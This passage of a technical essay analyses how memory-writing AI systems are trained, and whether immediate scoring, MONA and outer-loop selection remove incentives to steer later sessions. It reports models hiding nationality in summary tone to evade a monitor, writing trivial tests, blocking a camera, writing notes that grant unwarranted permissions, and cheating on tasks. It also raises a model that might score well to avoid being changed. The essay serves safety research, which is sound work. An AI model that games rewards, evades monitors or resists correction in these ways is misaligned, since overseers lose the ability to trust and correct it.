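|---|---|---|---|
| Final rating only | 8.79 | 7.04 | −0.30 |
| MemAgent | 8.98 | 9.35 | −0.28 |
| MaxIM | 9.00 | 4.27 | +0.05 |

GPT-4.1 produced the last two columns, so they too depend on a model's judgement, and the changes are small on a ten-point scale. Still, the assistant did slightly worse with two highly rated methods than with no memory. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the rating, which is based only on the last version of the record and so doesn't penalize earlier false claims that mislead the assistant during the conversation.

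One remedy is to use several checkers. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) describes a method that trains on pairs of similar summaries, keeping only those that all the checkers rank the same way. This removes pairs where one checker makes an unusual mistake, but not pairs where all the checkers make the same mistake. It's also sensible to evaluate a writer with checkers that it never trained on, as Pham and colleagues did, and with some human ratings. If a developer uses those checkers to choose among trained writers, they too gradually become less reliable as an independent test.

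### Old mistakes that count as evidence

A memory write usually builds on an existing store, so the designer of a checker has to decide whether the old store counts as part of the source. If the checker uses only today's conversation, it fails a true entry from last month that didn't come up again. If it also uses the old store, as TrustMem's verifier does, it can accept a new entry based on an old mistake.

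*KEEPER* defines *self-consistency bias* as the persistence of false claims that were already in the memory when an update began. It traces two claims through one episode of a simulated science task. Throughout the episode, the agent was in the kitchen and a metal pot was empty, and the observations showed both. At one point, the memory placed the agent in the bathroom and described an unknown substance in the pot. The next update corrected the location but kept the substance, even though the same observation contradicted both claims.

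After that, the false claim about the pot stayed through several more updates, became vague and finally disappeared, but no update recorded that the pot was empty. The location became wrong again after the correction. The researchers therefore distinguish *persistence*, where a false claim continues from one update to the next, *recurrence*, where it returns after a correction, and *omission*, where it disappears without being corrected.

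A verifier that accepts support from either the observation or the old memory would pass the persistent claim about the pot. It would reject the recurring error, because neither source places the agent in the bathroom. Omission adds no claim, so a faithfulness check would not reject it. A check for lost information might even penalise the writer for dropping the pot's contents if the verifier treated the old claim as true.

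The researchers chose this episode after seeing the results and tracked only two claims in it, so the episode shows that such errors can happen but not how often.

Small errors add up over many updates. In one of Jeong and colleagues' comparisons, an agent trained to imitate good summaries read papers in up to 25 steps. The papers supported only 75% of the claims in its final memory, compared with 98% for the untrained agent. If every claim were present from the start and had the same chance of going wrong at each step, an error rate of about 1.1% per step would produce the 75% figure. A check on any single update might well miss an error that rare.

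KEEPER's update-stability objective targets this problem by limiting how far an error in one memory can affect the next. But a representation that hardly varies also scores well on it, and a writer that forgets its history discards true claims along with false ones. The researchers therefore recommend measuring both how long errors last and how many valid facts survive.

A more direct remedy is to store each entry with its source passage and check every rewrite against that passage instead of the previous version of the memory. The false permission in Note C would then fail the check whenever a later update repeated it, because no passage could support it. The passages take up space, though, and an entry that combines several sessions needs one from each. Where the original text no longer exists, a verifier can only check whether the new memory agrees with the old one.

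## Whether immediate scoring removes the incentive to influence later sessions

Some false entries stay in a memory store only because nobody catches them, but others could get there because training rewards their effects. For example, training would reward the false permission in Note C if it led to quicker bookings. Immediate scoring is meant to remove this reward, but whether it does depends on details of the training set-up that a developer can easily get wrong.

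### The argument

Let $x_t$ be the source in session $t$, $m_t$ the note that the writer makes of it, and $S(x_t, m_t)$ the immediate score. The argument has four steps:

1. Training makes the writer more likely to produce $m_t$ when $S(x_t, m_t)$ is high.
2. In the next session, an agent reads $m_t$. The note changes what the agent does and how the user responds, so it changes $x_{t+1}$, the source of the next note.
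3. The next note earns $S(x_{t+1}, m_{t+1})$, and training credits that score to $m_{t+1}$ alone.
4. Two notes with the same score in session $t$ therefore get the same push from training, even if one leads to a quarrel in the next session and the other to a pleasant chat.

In symbols, reinforcement learning moves the writer's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t S(x_t, m_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m_t \mid x_t)\Big]$$

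where $\pi_\theta(m_t \mid x_t)$ is the probability that the writer produces this note from this source. Training that looks ahead replaces $S(x_t, m_t)$ with a sum over sessions:

$$G_t = S(x_t, m_t) + \gamma\, S(x_{t+1}, m_{t+1}) + \gamma^2 S(x_{t+2}, m_{t+2}) + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later scores count toward a note's reward. Myopic training uses $\gamma = 0$. With any larger value, the reward also includes the note's effect on later sources.

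*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if a path runs from its action, through that part, to its reward. For a memory writer, the path would run from the note, through the next session, to the note's reward. Immediate scoring removes the arrow from the next session to the reward. It leaves the arrow from the note to the next session, because a memory that changed nothing later would be useless. The allergy in Note B ought to change which cake the agent suggests. The argument concerns only the writer's reason for including the allergy, which should be that the user mentioned it and the score counts it.

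### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that change their own future inputs. Its main example is a news recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. Similarly, a memory writer can improve its score by recording sessions better or by writing notes that make later sessions easier to record.

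They use four terms for such an incentive:

| Term | Meaning | For the memory writer |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The behaviour would improve performance | Notes that lead to short, simple sessions would raise the average score over a month |
| Hidden | The learner would not pick the behaviour up more often than by chance, however much capacity and training it had | Each note's reward stops at its own session |
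| Revealed | With enough capacity and training, the learner would pick it up | Each note's reward includes later scores |
| Pursued | The learner actually does it | The writer produces such notes |

Immediate scoring removes the incentive from the score of a single note, because nothing in a later session can change $S(x_t, m_t)$. The incentive remains in the average score over many sessions, which developers use to compare systems. Immediate scoring therefore hides the incentive from the writer, although influencing later sessions can still raise the average. Hiding the incentive can be enough to keep the writer from acting on it, but a change elsewhere in the training process can reveal it again, as Krueger and colleagues showed by adding a second process that selected among learners.

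The last two terms matter for testing because a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive if the behaviour is too hard to learn or training was too short. A developer who inspects a thousand notes and finds no steering can't tell from that whether the incentive is hidden or the writer is not yet good enough to act on it.

### Four conditions

The argument works only if:

- the score depends on nothing except the source and the note
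- no credit passes from one session to another
- the judge does not forecast later sessions
- the source is complete before the writer starts, and the score can't train whatever produced it.

A score can break the first of these without waiting for a later session. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) describes an agent that extracts memories from finished tasks. The system screens each memory by returning to a saved moment in a task and measuring how far the memory shifts the agent's probabilities for its next action. Most of the 2,785 candidates from ALFWorld's household tasks barely shifted them, and the system keeps those with a measurable influence. This makes sense for advice, which is useless if it never changes an action, but it would be a mistake to reward records of what happened in the same way. The invented entry "The user lets the assistant book services without asking" shifts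 the next action far more than "The piano goes into storage", so a writer rewarded this way would learn to prefer it.

The condition on the source fails when one model both talks to the user and writes the notes, and the score trains everything it says in the session. The model can then score higher by keeping conversations easy to record. It might ask only yes/no questions, steer the user away from complicated subjects or end the session early. It could also put support for its notes into the transcript by saying "As you agreed, I'll book without asking", if the verifier doesn't distinguish the speakers. Applying the score only to the words of the note prevents this. Rae and colleagues similarly stopped their compression loss from changing the activations that the memory had to hold.

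### Adding up scores across sessions

The two notes about the removal firm show the effect of assigning credit across sessions. Note D holds the cheap quote, the free date and the friend's recommendation. Note E holds the broken wardrobe, the user's condition about insurance and the missing certificate. They tied on coverage and faithfulness, but suppose the score also includes a penalty for length, and Note E needs more words to state the condition. Note D then scores 0.9 and Note E 0.8.

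An agent that reads Note D books the firm. The user objects, the agent cancels, and they change the date twice. The next note scores only 0.6 because the session is long and later facts keep replacing earlier ones. An agent that reads Note E asks about the certificate, the user says it should arrive on Friday, and the next note scores 0.9.

| Note | Score now | Score of the next note | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
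| D | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Myopic training favours Note D, and training on the sum favours Note E. With a discount factor $\gamma$, Note E scores higher when $0.8 + 0.9\gamma > 0.9 + 0.6\gamma$, which means $\gamma > 1/3$.

In this case the note that serves the user better, E, has the higher sum, which is the appeal of looking ahead. But E wins because it leads to a session that is easy to record, and the sum doesn't measure the user's interests. Suppose a third note, F, holds facts 4 and 5 and adds the invented claim that the user doesn't want to be asked questions, which lowers its score to 0.75. In the next session the agent asks nothing, the user types one line and leaves, and the writer records that line perfectly, for a score of 1.0. Note F's sum is 1.75, the highest of the three. Myopic training ranks F last, while training on the sum ranks it first whenever $\gamma$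 is above one half.

Developers can create an incentive to influence later sessions without intending to, by treating several sessions as one attempt and giving every write the attempt's total reward. In *Supersede* (2026), a training episode lasts six to eight sessions, and the method compares whole attempts at the episode. Early on, a user mentions a fact, such as the city they live in. A later session changes that fact, and other sessions add distractions. Letting credit cross sessions makes sense here because the writer has to learn to keep the right city in memory despite the distractions. But if a developer used an immediate score in episodes like these and added up the results, the training would not be myopic, even though each score was immediate.

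The effect is probably strongest when earlier memory counts as support for later claims, as it does for TrustMem's verifier. Suppose a false claim lowers a note's score by 0.2 when the writer first records it. Once the claim is in the store, the verifier accepts later entries that depend on it, which adds 0.05 to each later session's score. Training on an undiscounted sum of scores favours the false claim if it helps in more than four later sessions. Broad claims would raise later scores the most, since "The user is happy with whatever the assistant suggests" can support almost any later entry about what the user agreed to.

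Myopic training solves only part of this. It gives the writer no reason to plant the claim, since doing so only lowers its score by 0.2. But once the claim is there, perhaps by mistake, each later note that builds on it gets the extra 0.05 within its own session. Removing the incentive entirely requires both credit that stops at the end of the session and a verifier that checks each claim against what the user originally said.

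### When the judge rates what is important

Many immediate scores, including those of TrustMem, QuestEval and HaluMem, involve importance. The judge can assess importance from the source if it means how prominent something is there. If it means what someone will need later, the judge has to predict that need, and the prediction becomes part of the reward.

*Non-myopia stories*, an online essay on how a system trained for short-term reward might come to act for long-term results, gives the example of an AI that adds features to a company's software. A person rates each feature immediately by guessing how many new users it will attract. The AI can earn high ratings by making the same guess, so it may learn to predict user growth and choose features accordingly. It would then be choosing actions for their effects months later, even though every reward is immediate.

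A memory writer could still learn to influence later sessions if a judge scores each note by predicting how useful it will be. Suppose the judge rates sessions as better when the user stays calm. The writer might then learn to record that the user gets upset on hearing about problems, because the judge would predict that this note leads to calmer sessions. Even if the note is true, the writer has chosen it for its effect on what the agent will say.

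People who favour this kind of feedback reply that rewarding a forecast is much safer than rewarding an outcome. The judge makes its forecast from the source and the note before any later session happens, so the writer gets no reward for an effect that the judge doesn't foresee, or foresees and dislikes. If a note about the user's temper is meant to influence later sessions, a judge that recognises this can mark it down, whereas a reward based on how those sessions went would go up if the note worked. Critics answer that the judge's feedback can't train a capable writer unless the judge predicts outcomes and rates them, and that the writer will then look for notes that lead to highly rated predictions, including mistaken ones.

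Some of this disagreement disappears if the forecast is about which facts will be useful rather than which notes will be. A developer can decide in advance that allergies, dates and conditions count double, or have a model weight the facts in the source before the writer produces anything. The weights still contain a guess about the future. But the writer can't raise its score by wording a note to influence a later agent, because the score depends only on which of the weighted facts the note contains. If a judge instead reads the note and rates how helpful it will be, the writer could raise its score that way.

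### MONA

The best-developed method for combining short-sighted training with far-sighted feedback is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent an agent from learning plans over several steps that earn a high reward but that its overseer wouldn't want and might not notice. At each step $i$, the agent in state $s_i$ learns to choose the action that maximises

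$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. MONA leaves out the rewards the agent later collects, which ordinary reinforcement learning would add. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has no such incentive beyond the current step. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well.

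In one of Farquhar and colleagues' three experiments, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a loan application and rewrites it without the applicant's nationality. It then decides whether to grant the loan from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalises any mention of nationality. They built the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The rewritten application works like a note in a memory system, and the decision like a later session that depends on it.

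Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. For example, it described the finances of a Welsh applicant who earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113 favourably. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it warned that very little income was left over. It accepted one applicant and rejected the other. The model was more accurate than it could have been without the nationality, and the monitor penalised almost nothing. When the researchers swapped nationalities in the test data, the model's performance dropped sharply. Under MONA, the model did about as well as possible without the nationality, and the swap made no difference. Both results held across five runs.

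This is the clearest evidence that credit from a later step can teach a model to write a summary for its hidden effect, and that cutting off that credit prevents this. The test was small, with only two steps, and the researchers made nationality more informative than it would be in real data. The monitor also mattered less than one might expect. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same, probably because the model already tended not to mention it.

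In another experiment, the model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The model is rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they are thorough. With ordinary training, it wrote correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them but failed a separate, better set. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward, but its code did better on the separate tests.

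The last experiment is a simple grid game. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by first blocking a camera that would otherwise end the game. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the published data that a neural network used this trick in 91.5% of games under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA with a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained model of it, the agent still never cheated, but it did what was intended in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent had probably not learned the game. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer.

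### How the overseer reaches its forecast

Whether immediate scoring removes the incentive depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result served as approval. The training was as short-sighted as before, but the trick came back. The model learned to put the nationality into the tone of the summary, which the frozen copy responded to. Freezing the reader prevents a writer from cooperating with its future self, but the writer can still learn what influences the frozen reader.

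They rank the ways of producing approval by how far each depends on outcomes. Applied to notes, the ranking looks like this, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer rates a note | What can earn the writer a higher rating |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the user's business itself with the help of the note | Content that the overseer would know how to use |
| Predicts how much the note will help the agent | Content whose benefit the overseer can see |
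| Relies on a stronger forecaster | Also effects that the forecaster notices but doesn't explain |
| Runs the next session with a fixed reader | Anything that moves the fixed reader |
| Runs a simulated session with the agent itself | Anything that works on the agent in the simulation |
| Waits for the real session | Anything that works |

Several memory systems described earlier belong near the lower end. Mem-α's reward comes from a frozen model that answers questions from the finished store, and TrustMem combines such a reward with a verifier's score. TrustMem's reward therefore has the same structure as the one in the loan experiment, where one part checks the text and another depends on what a reader later does with it. Farquhar and colleagues advise against combining a monitor's score with credit from later steps unless the developer can tolerate hidden messages. The memory systems run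 less risk than this advice suggests as long as their readers only answer questions with fixed answers.

SumOne's reconstruction reward also runs a frozen model on each summary, but a judge compares the output with the source, so influencing the frozen model raises the writer's reward only when it brings the output closer to the source. The writer might still learn abbreviations that the frozen model can decode and people can't, though nobody has reported this. That would be bad for anyone who reads the memory store as a record.

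An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy if its overseer can't recognise it as good. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against MONA for the systems of that time because the harm those systems could do was limited. They recommended it for cases where a developer can't rely on a monitor to catch every failure.

### Influence without an incentive

Removing a memory writer's incentive to influence later sessions is different from giving it an incentive to avoid influencing them. Krueger and colleagues make this distinction for recommenders. They don't want a system that tries to change people's preferences, but they also don't want one that tries to prevent change, because people should be able to change their minds when they meet good arguments. A penalty for influence would be worse in a memory system, because the note with the least effect on later sessions is an empty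 one, followed by one too vague for any agent to act on.

Removing the incentive also doesn't make the influence harmless. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that removing it is safe only if the thing being influenced is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable thing to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being dropped or used as a hammer. A person's political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense. Farquhar and colleagues consider proving stability an open problem.

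There is evidence that agents with memory are unstable. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the model then wrote a note. The researchers loaded the note into a fresh session and gave the model a simulated high-stakes task, such as a payment run, where it should have checked with the user or inspected the details first.

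Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of these tasks. With notes, the rates were 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the type of task. In one note, Sonnet 4.6 told later agents to go ahead without asking this user first, even when deleting things. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. In a separate experiment, the models repaired outdated software tests and took notes on the procedure. With those notes, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of a set of impossible programming tasks, up from 29%, while Claude Fable 5 was barely affected.

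These experiments didn't reward notes for their effect on later sessions, but the developers may have done so when they trained the models, so the results don't rule out an incentive for this influence. They do show that ordinary overgeneralisation can produce a note very much like Note C. The test conditions were also harsh, since the researchers chose later tasks to which the user's remark didn't apply and showed the model the note every time.

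A good faithfulness check would catch some of these notes, because "no need to check with me", said during a clean-up, doesn't support a general rule. But it wouldn't prevent all the harm. When Liang and colleagues gave the models the raw transcript instead of a note, the rate of unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60%. A transcript is perfectly faithful, so the remaining harm comes from how the agent reads it, which no score on the writing can correct.

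### Long-term aims from other training

A language model has already had extensive training before its notes are first scored, and it may already choose what to write for its effect on later sessions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit of MONA. Their method removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for long-term plans, but a model may still pursue such plans because of a "character" that developers have instilled in it.

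*Non-myopia stories* collects several ways a model could come to influence later sessions even when it is scored immediately. A model trained on human writing can imitate people, and people plan ahead. They often word a diary entry or a note to a colleague to get a particular reaction, and the model may do the same. Training may also favour aims without a time limit because they are simpler. "Help this user" is a shorter rule than "help this user until the session ends", so a model might learn the first even if training only ever tested the second. The essay also describes a model that has long-term aims of its own and scores well during training to avoid being changed. These are arguments, not experimental results, and the last is the most speculative.

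A model may also consider later sessions simply because its instructions tell it to, whatever its training rewarded. Claude Code, for example, instructs the model to save what would be useful in a future conversation. A developer who wants notes that only record the session would have to change the instructions as well as the score.

Myopic training works against such aims only when acting on them lowers the score. The invention in Note F lowered its score by 0.05 compared with Note E, so training on the immediate score would make notes like it rarer. But Notes D and E had the same score before the length penalty, so training on that score would favor neither, and the model's existing tendencies would determine which it writes. A model that tends to favor finishing tasks could keep writing Note D indefinitely. The closer a score comes to counting facts, the more ties of this kind it produces,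 which is another reason to check notes for missing qualifications.

A developer could test for these tendencies by giving the writer the same sessions twice, saying once that an agent will act on the notes and once that they will go into an archive no agent reads. Some differences would be legitimate, since notes for an agent need more practical detail than notes for an archive. It would be more worrying if unsupported claims, or omissions of awkward facts such as the missing certificate, appeared mainly in the notes meant for an agent. A model that recognised the test could write the same notes both times, so finding a difference would be more informative than finding none.

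## How the incentive returns through model selection, correlated data and mixed rewards

Developers usually save several versions of a memory writer during training, try different prompts and length limits, and keep whatever works best over many sessions. Selecting among trained systems or settings by their results is an *outer loop*, and training each system is the *inner loop*. An outer loop can favour writers whose notes influence later sessions, even if each inner-loop score counts nothing that happens after its own session ends.

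Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the effect on learners with only one or two adjustable numbers. In each of their two tests, a learner can do well either as the designers intended or by changing the data it will meet later, and it passes if it keeps to the intended way.

### A worse prediction now, an easier target later

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best predictions are 0 and 0. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of $\sigma^2$, unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5. In that case the first number is exactly zero. The expected loss per step is

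$$\underbrace{\sigma^2 + 1}_{\text{always predicting } 0} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{0 + 1 + 0.5^2}_{\text{always predicting just over } 0.5}$$

The distorted prediction therefore lowers the average loss whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25. Within a single step it only raises the loss, by 0.25, because the target doesn't become easier until the next step.

Plain gradient descent, which adjusts the predictions to reduce the error on the current step, ignored the opportunity. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which works in rounds:

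1. Train a group of learners in parallel for an interval of $T$ steps.
2. Compare their performance on the last step of the interval.
3. Overwrite the parameters and settings of the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.
4. Randomly change the settings, such as the learning rate, and start the next interval.

The loss function stayed the same, yet large populations often learned to predict more than 0.5 for the second number. Gradient descent kept pushing that prediction towards zero, but learners that predicted more than 0.5 tended to finish a round with lower losses, and the outer loop replaced other learners with copies of them. Ordinary tuning is less able to do this because it affects behaviour only through the settings and doesn't copy what a learner has learned.

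### Cooperating with a later self

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did one step earlier:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more at the current step and lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. With a discount of zero, only the current reward counts, so a myopic agent should defect, and it passes the test by doing so. Cooperating fails the test because it means giving up reward now to improve one's own future conditions. A memory writer would do the same if it accepted a lower score for today's note because the note made tomorrow's session easier to record.

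The agents learned by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, with the discount set to zero. They defected when trained this way alone, but many cooperated when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. In tests with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent for the outer loop to copy. Shorter intervals between rounds of copying also increased cooperation, because they allow more rounds.

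Cooperation appeared even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop compares nothing but current rewards. An example in their appendix starts with five cooperating agents, one of which begins to defect. Following the rules from there, with one agent overwritten after each step, gives this sequence:

| Step | First agent | Second agent | Other three | What selection does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
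| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | 0 | Copies the first over the second |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | 0 | Copies the second over the first |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over the first |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over the first |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over the second |

By step 6 all five cooperate again. A defector looks best for one step, and after that its reward reflects its own earlier defection.

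Krueger and colleagues also replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner that adjusted the agents to raise their total reward over the last $T$ steps. Cooperation appeared again, but only when $T$ was greater than one. The effect therefore doesn't depend on copying. Any strong enough outer loop that measures results over more than one step can produce it.

### Correlated data without an outer loop

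Some learners failed the second test without an outer loop. They used Q-learning, which keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action. They picked the action with the higher average nine times in ten and otherwise chose at random. The discount was again zero, so the averages included only immediate rewards.

If both previous actions were equally common, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But a learner that usually repeats itself rarely sees the two cases equally often. If the current action matches the previous one a share $q$ of the time, the averages are

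$$Q(\text{cooperate}) = q - 1 \qquad\qquad Q(\text{defect}) = \tfrac{1}{2} - q$$

Cooperation looks better when $q$ exceeds 3/4. The learner cannot distinguish a good action from one it tends to take in good circumstances, and it created those circumstances itself one step earlier.

In three of five runs, the learners kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, as they did in 10 of 30 runs in a larger set. The averages for cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07, so defecting never had a clear advantage. Runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000 showed the same pattern. But the learners kept cooperating only when they started with an artificial first memory of defecting twice in a row and a previous action fixed as cooperation. Without that start, every learner ended up defecting. The result shows that correlated data can undo the effect of a discount of zero, but it gives little evidence of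 how often this would happen.

REINFORCE alone passed because each of its choices is an independent draw from the current probabilities, so the effect of the previous action averages out. A memory writer gets similar protection if training compares several notes for the same source and store, but not if developers pool notes from different histories. Suppose two versions of a writer each produce 500 notes for their own users, and one version's notes discourage users from raising complicated matters. As a result, 30% of its sessions are easy to record, against 10% for the other version. If only notes on easy sessions score high enough for the next round of training data, the discouraging version supplies 150 of the 200 chosen notes. The next writer learns mostly from the notes that discouraged users, although nobody added up scores across sessions.

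### Rotating learners among environments

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* as a remedy. It trains $N$ learners in parallel in $N$ copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. If a learner sacrifices reward to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Population-based training compares learners with each other, so the sacrifice helps a competitor. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy within that interval.

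Swapping brought both tests close to the results without an outer loop, and all the Q-learning runs passed. The exception was small populations with short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with 10 learners and an interval of one. One possible reason is that the learners descended from the same agent. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, found that the final agents in the runs it examined all descended from a single initial agent. If the learner that inherits an environment is a copy of the one that improved it, the improvement still benefits the same lineage.

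Swapping failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network predicted which article a user would click. Users became more interested in the topic it ranked first, and those who disliked the top article came back less often. Every ten steps, the outer loop copied the more accurate of 20 recommenders over the less accurate ones, without tuning any settings. This is much like choosing among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training.

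With copying, accuracy improved faster, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Among equally accurate recommenders, copying increased these changes only when accuracy was above 60%, and reduced them when it was lower. Krueger and colleagues built audience change into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection increased it. Their main results held only when the starting audience was about evenly mixed and users left faster than their interests shifted.

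Swapping had little effect on that change, and when used without copying, it mainly slowed learning. The 20 audiences began identical and drifted apart, so a recommender that suited one could be wrong for the next. Users' memory stores would drift apart in the same way, which is a reason to doubt that swapping would work well for memory writers.

### Outer loops around a memory writer

These experiments show that selection can make a myopically trained learner act for later results, in very small systems that the researchers designed to contain the incentive. Extending this result to a language model that writes notes is an inference. No one appears to have published a repeat of the outer-loop tests on language models. The nearest evidence is from Farquhar and colleagues' MONA experiments, which compare two ways of assigning credit within training.

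Training on the immediate score discourages notes like Note F, which invents the claim that the user dislikes questions. But if a developer has three checkpoints that tend to write Notes D, E and F respectively, and picks the one with the best average score over two sessions, they will pick the one that tends to write F.

How much an outer loop can do depends on what it selects:

| What the developer selects by multi-session results | How influence on later sessions could get in |
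|---|---|
| Length limit | Indirectly, for example through a tight limit that squeezes out conditions and warnings |
| Checkpoint | Through habits that happen to differ between saved versions |
| Prompt or memory code | Directly, because the search can produce an instruction to record that a user dislikes questions |
| A population with copied parameters | Through habits that build up over many rounds |

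A single choice probably has a small effect. Suppose ten checkpoints write steering notes 5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the correlation between this habit and the multi-session result is 0.3. If both are roughly normal, the best of ten lies about 1.54 standard deviations above average in its results, so its expected share of steering notes is higher by

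$$0.3 \times 1.54 \times 2 \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

The effect of one round of selection is hardly noticeable, but twenty rounds, with fresh variation in each, would raise the share from 5% to about 23%. Training on the immediate score between rounds would push the share back down, and whether it rises overall depends on how much a steering note lowers that score.

Searches of this kind are already common. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) has a language model propose memory designs. In one setting, the model's instructions make higher accuracy on the test dataset "the entire criterion". They forbid hard-coded shortcuts that game the score, but a design whose notes made later sessions easier would not break that rule. *MemPro* (2026) evolves both the prompts and the code of a memory system, and *M⋆* (2026) searches for a separate memory program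 for each task, including conversation and planning in simulated environments. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the population method to language models, though not to memory writing. As with training rewards, selection by completed tasks or satisfied users would favour steering notes more than selection by answers to fixed questions would.

Checkpoint choice can also matter a great deal simply because reward can swing during training. Yang and colleagues report TrustMem's results from the checkpoint at step 85, and a version trained without the ranking loss lost much of its reward late in training. A developer who faces such swings needs some measure for choosing a checkpoint, because the last one may not be the best.

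Farquhar and colleagues also warn that an agent trained with their myopic method can still find a multi-step trick by accident, if the first step scores well by itself. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such tricks. An outer loop makes this less reassuring, because it keeps the accidental tricks that score well.

### Mixed rewards

Many systems add immediate rewards to a reward for later success, and these often help. *MaxIM*'s paper-reading agent, for instance, did better with information rewards and the final result together than with the final result alone. But the reward for later success remains, so the agent still has an incentive to influence later sessions.

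*Learning to Remember* (2026) gives the clearest case. Its reward for memory session $k$ in run $i$ is

$$R^{i,k}_{mem} = 0.5\, r^{i,k}_{tool} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r^{i,j}_{outcome}$$

The first term is the share of the session's memory operations that are valid, and the second is the average result on the $M$ questions that follow. Every memory session in the run gets the same second term. A note that misleads a later agent still counts as a valid operation, so the first term does not discourage it. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) scores each memory operation separately and also rewards the whole run when the final memory agrees with the evidence, but the run's reward still depends partly on whether the task succeeded.

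Let $S$ be the immediate score of a note, $G$ the later result and $\lambda$ the weight on the immediate score, so that the reward is $G + \lambda S$. If a steering note raises $G$ by $\Delta G$ and lowers $S$ by $d$, training favours it when

$$\Delta G > \lambda d$$

Note C has one unsupported claim in four, so its faithfulness score is lower by $d = 0.25$. If $G$ runs from 0 to 1, the immediate score would need four times the weight of the later result to outweigh the largest possible gain. TrustMem gives its verifier a tenth of the weight. A faithfulness score doesn't fall for a note that misleads by leaving things out, as Note D does, so $d = 0$ and no weight is large enough.

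Reversing the proportions, so that a small reward for later use supplements a large immediate score, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When notes tie on the immediate score, even a tiny reward for later use decides between them. This can usefully teach the writer to record the allergy rather than the piano, but it can also teach the writer to leave out a condition that slows a booking down.

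Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with programming tests used a mixed reward, in which writing correct tests had a tenth of the weight of writing code that passed them. The immediate reward for correct tests didn't stop ordinary reinforcement learning from teaching the model to write trivial tests, since those still count as correct.

In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also trained a model while a frozen copy made the decisions. The model first learned a version of the nationality trick that needed little coordination between summary and decision. It found a better version, which needed more coordination, only later in ordinary training. Early checks of a writer trained under a mixed reward could therefore miss what it learns later. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

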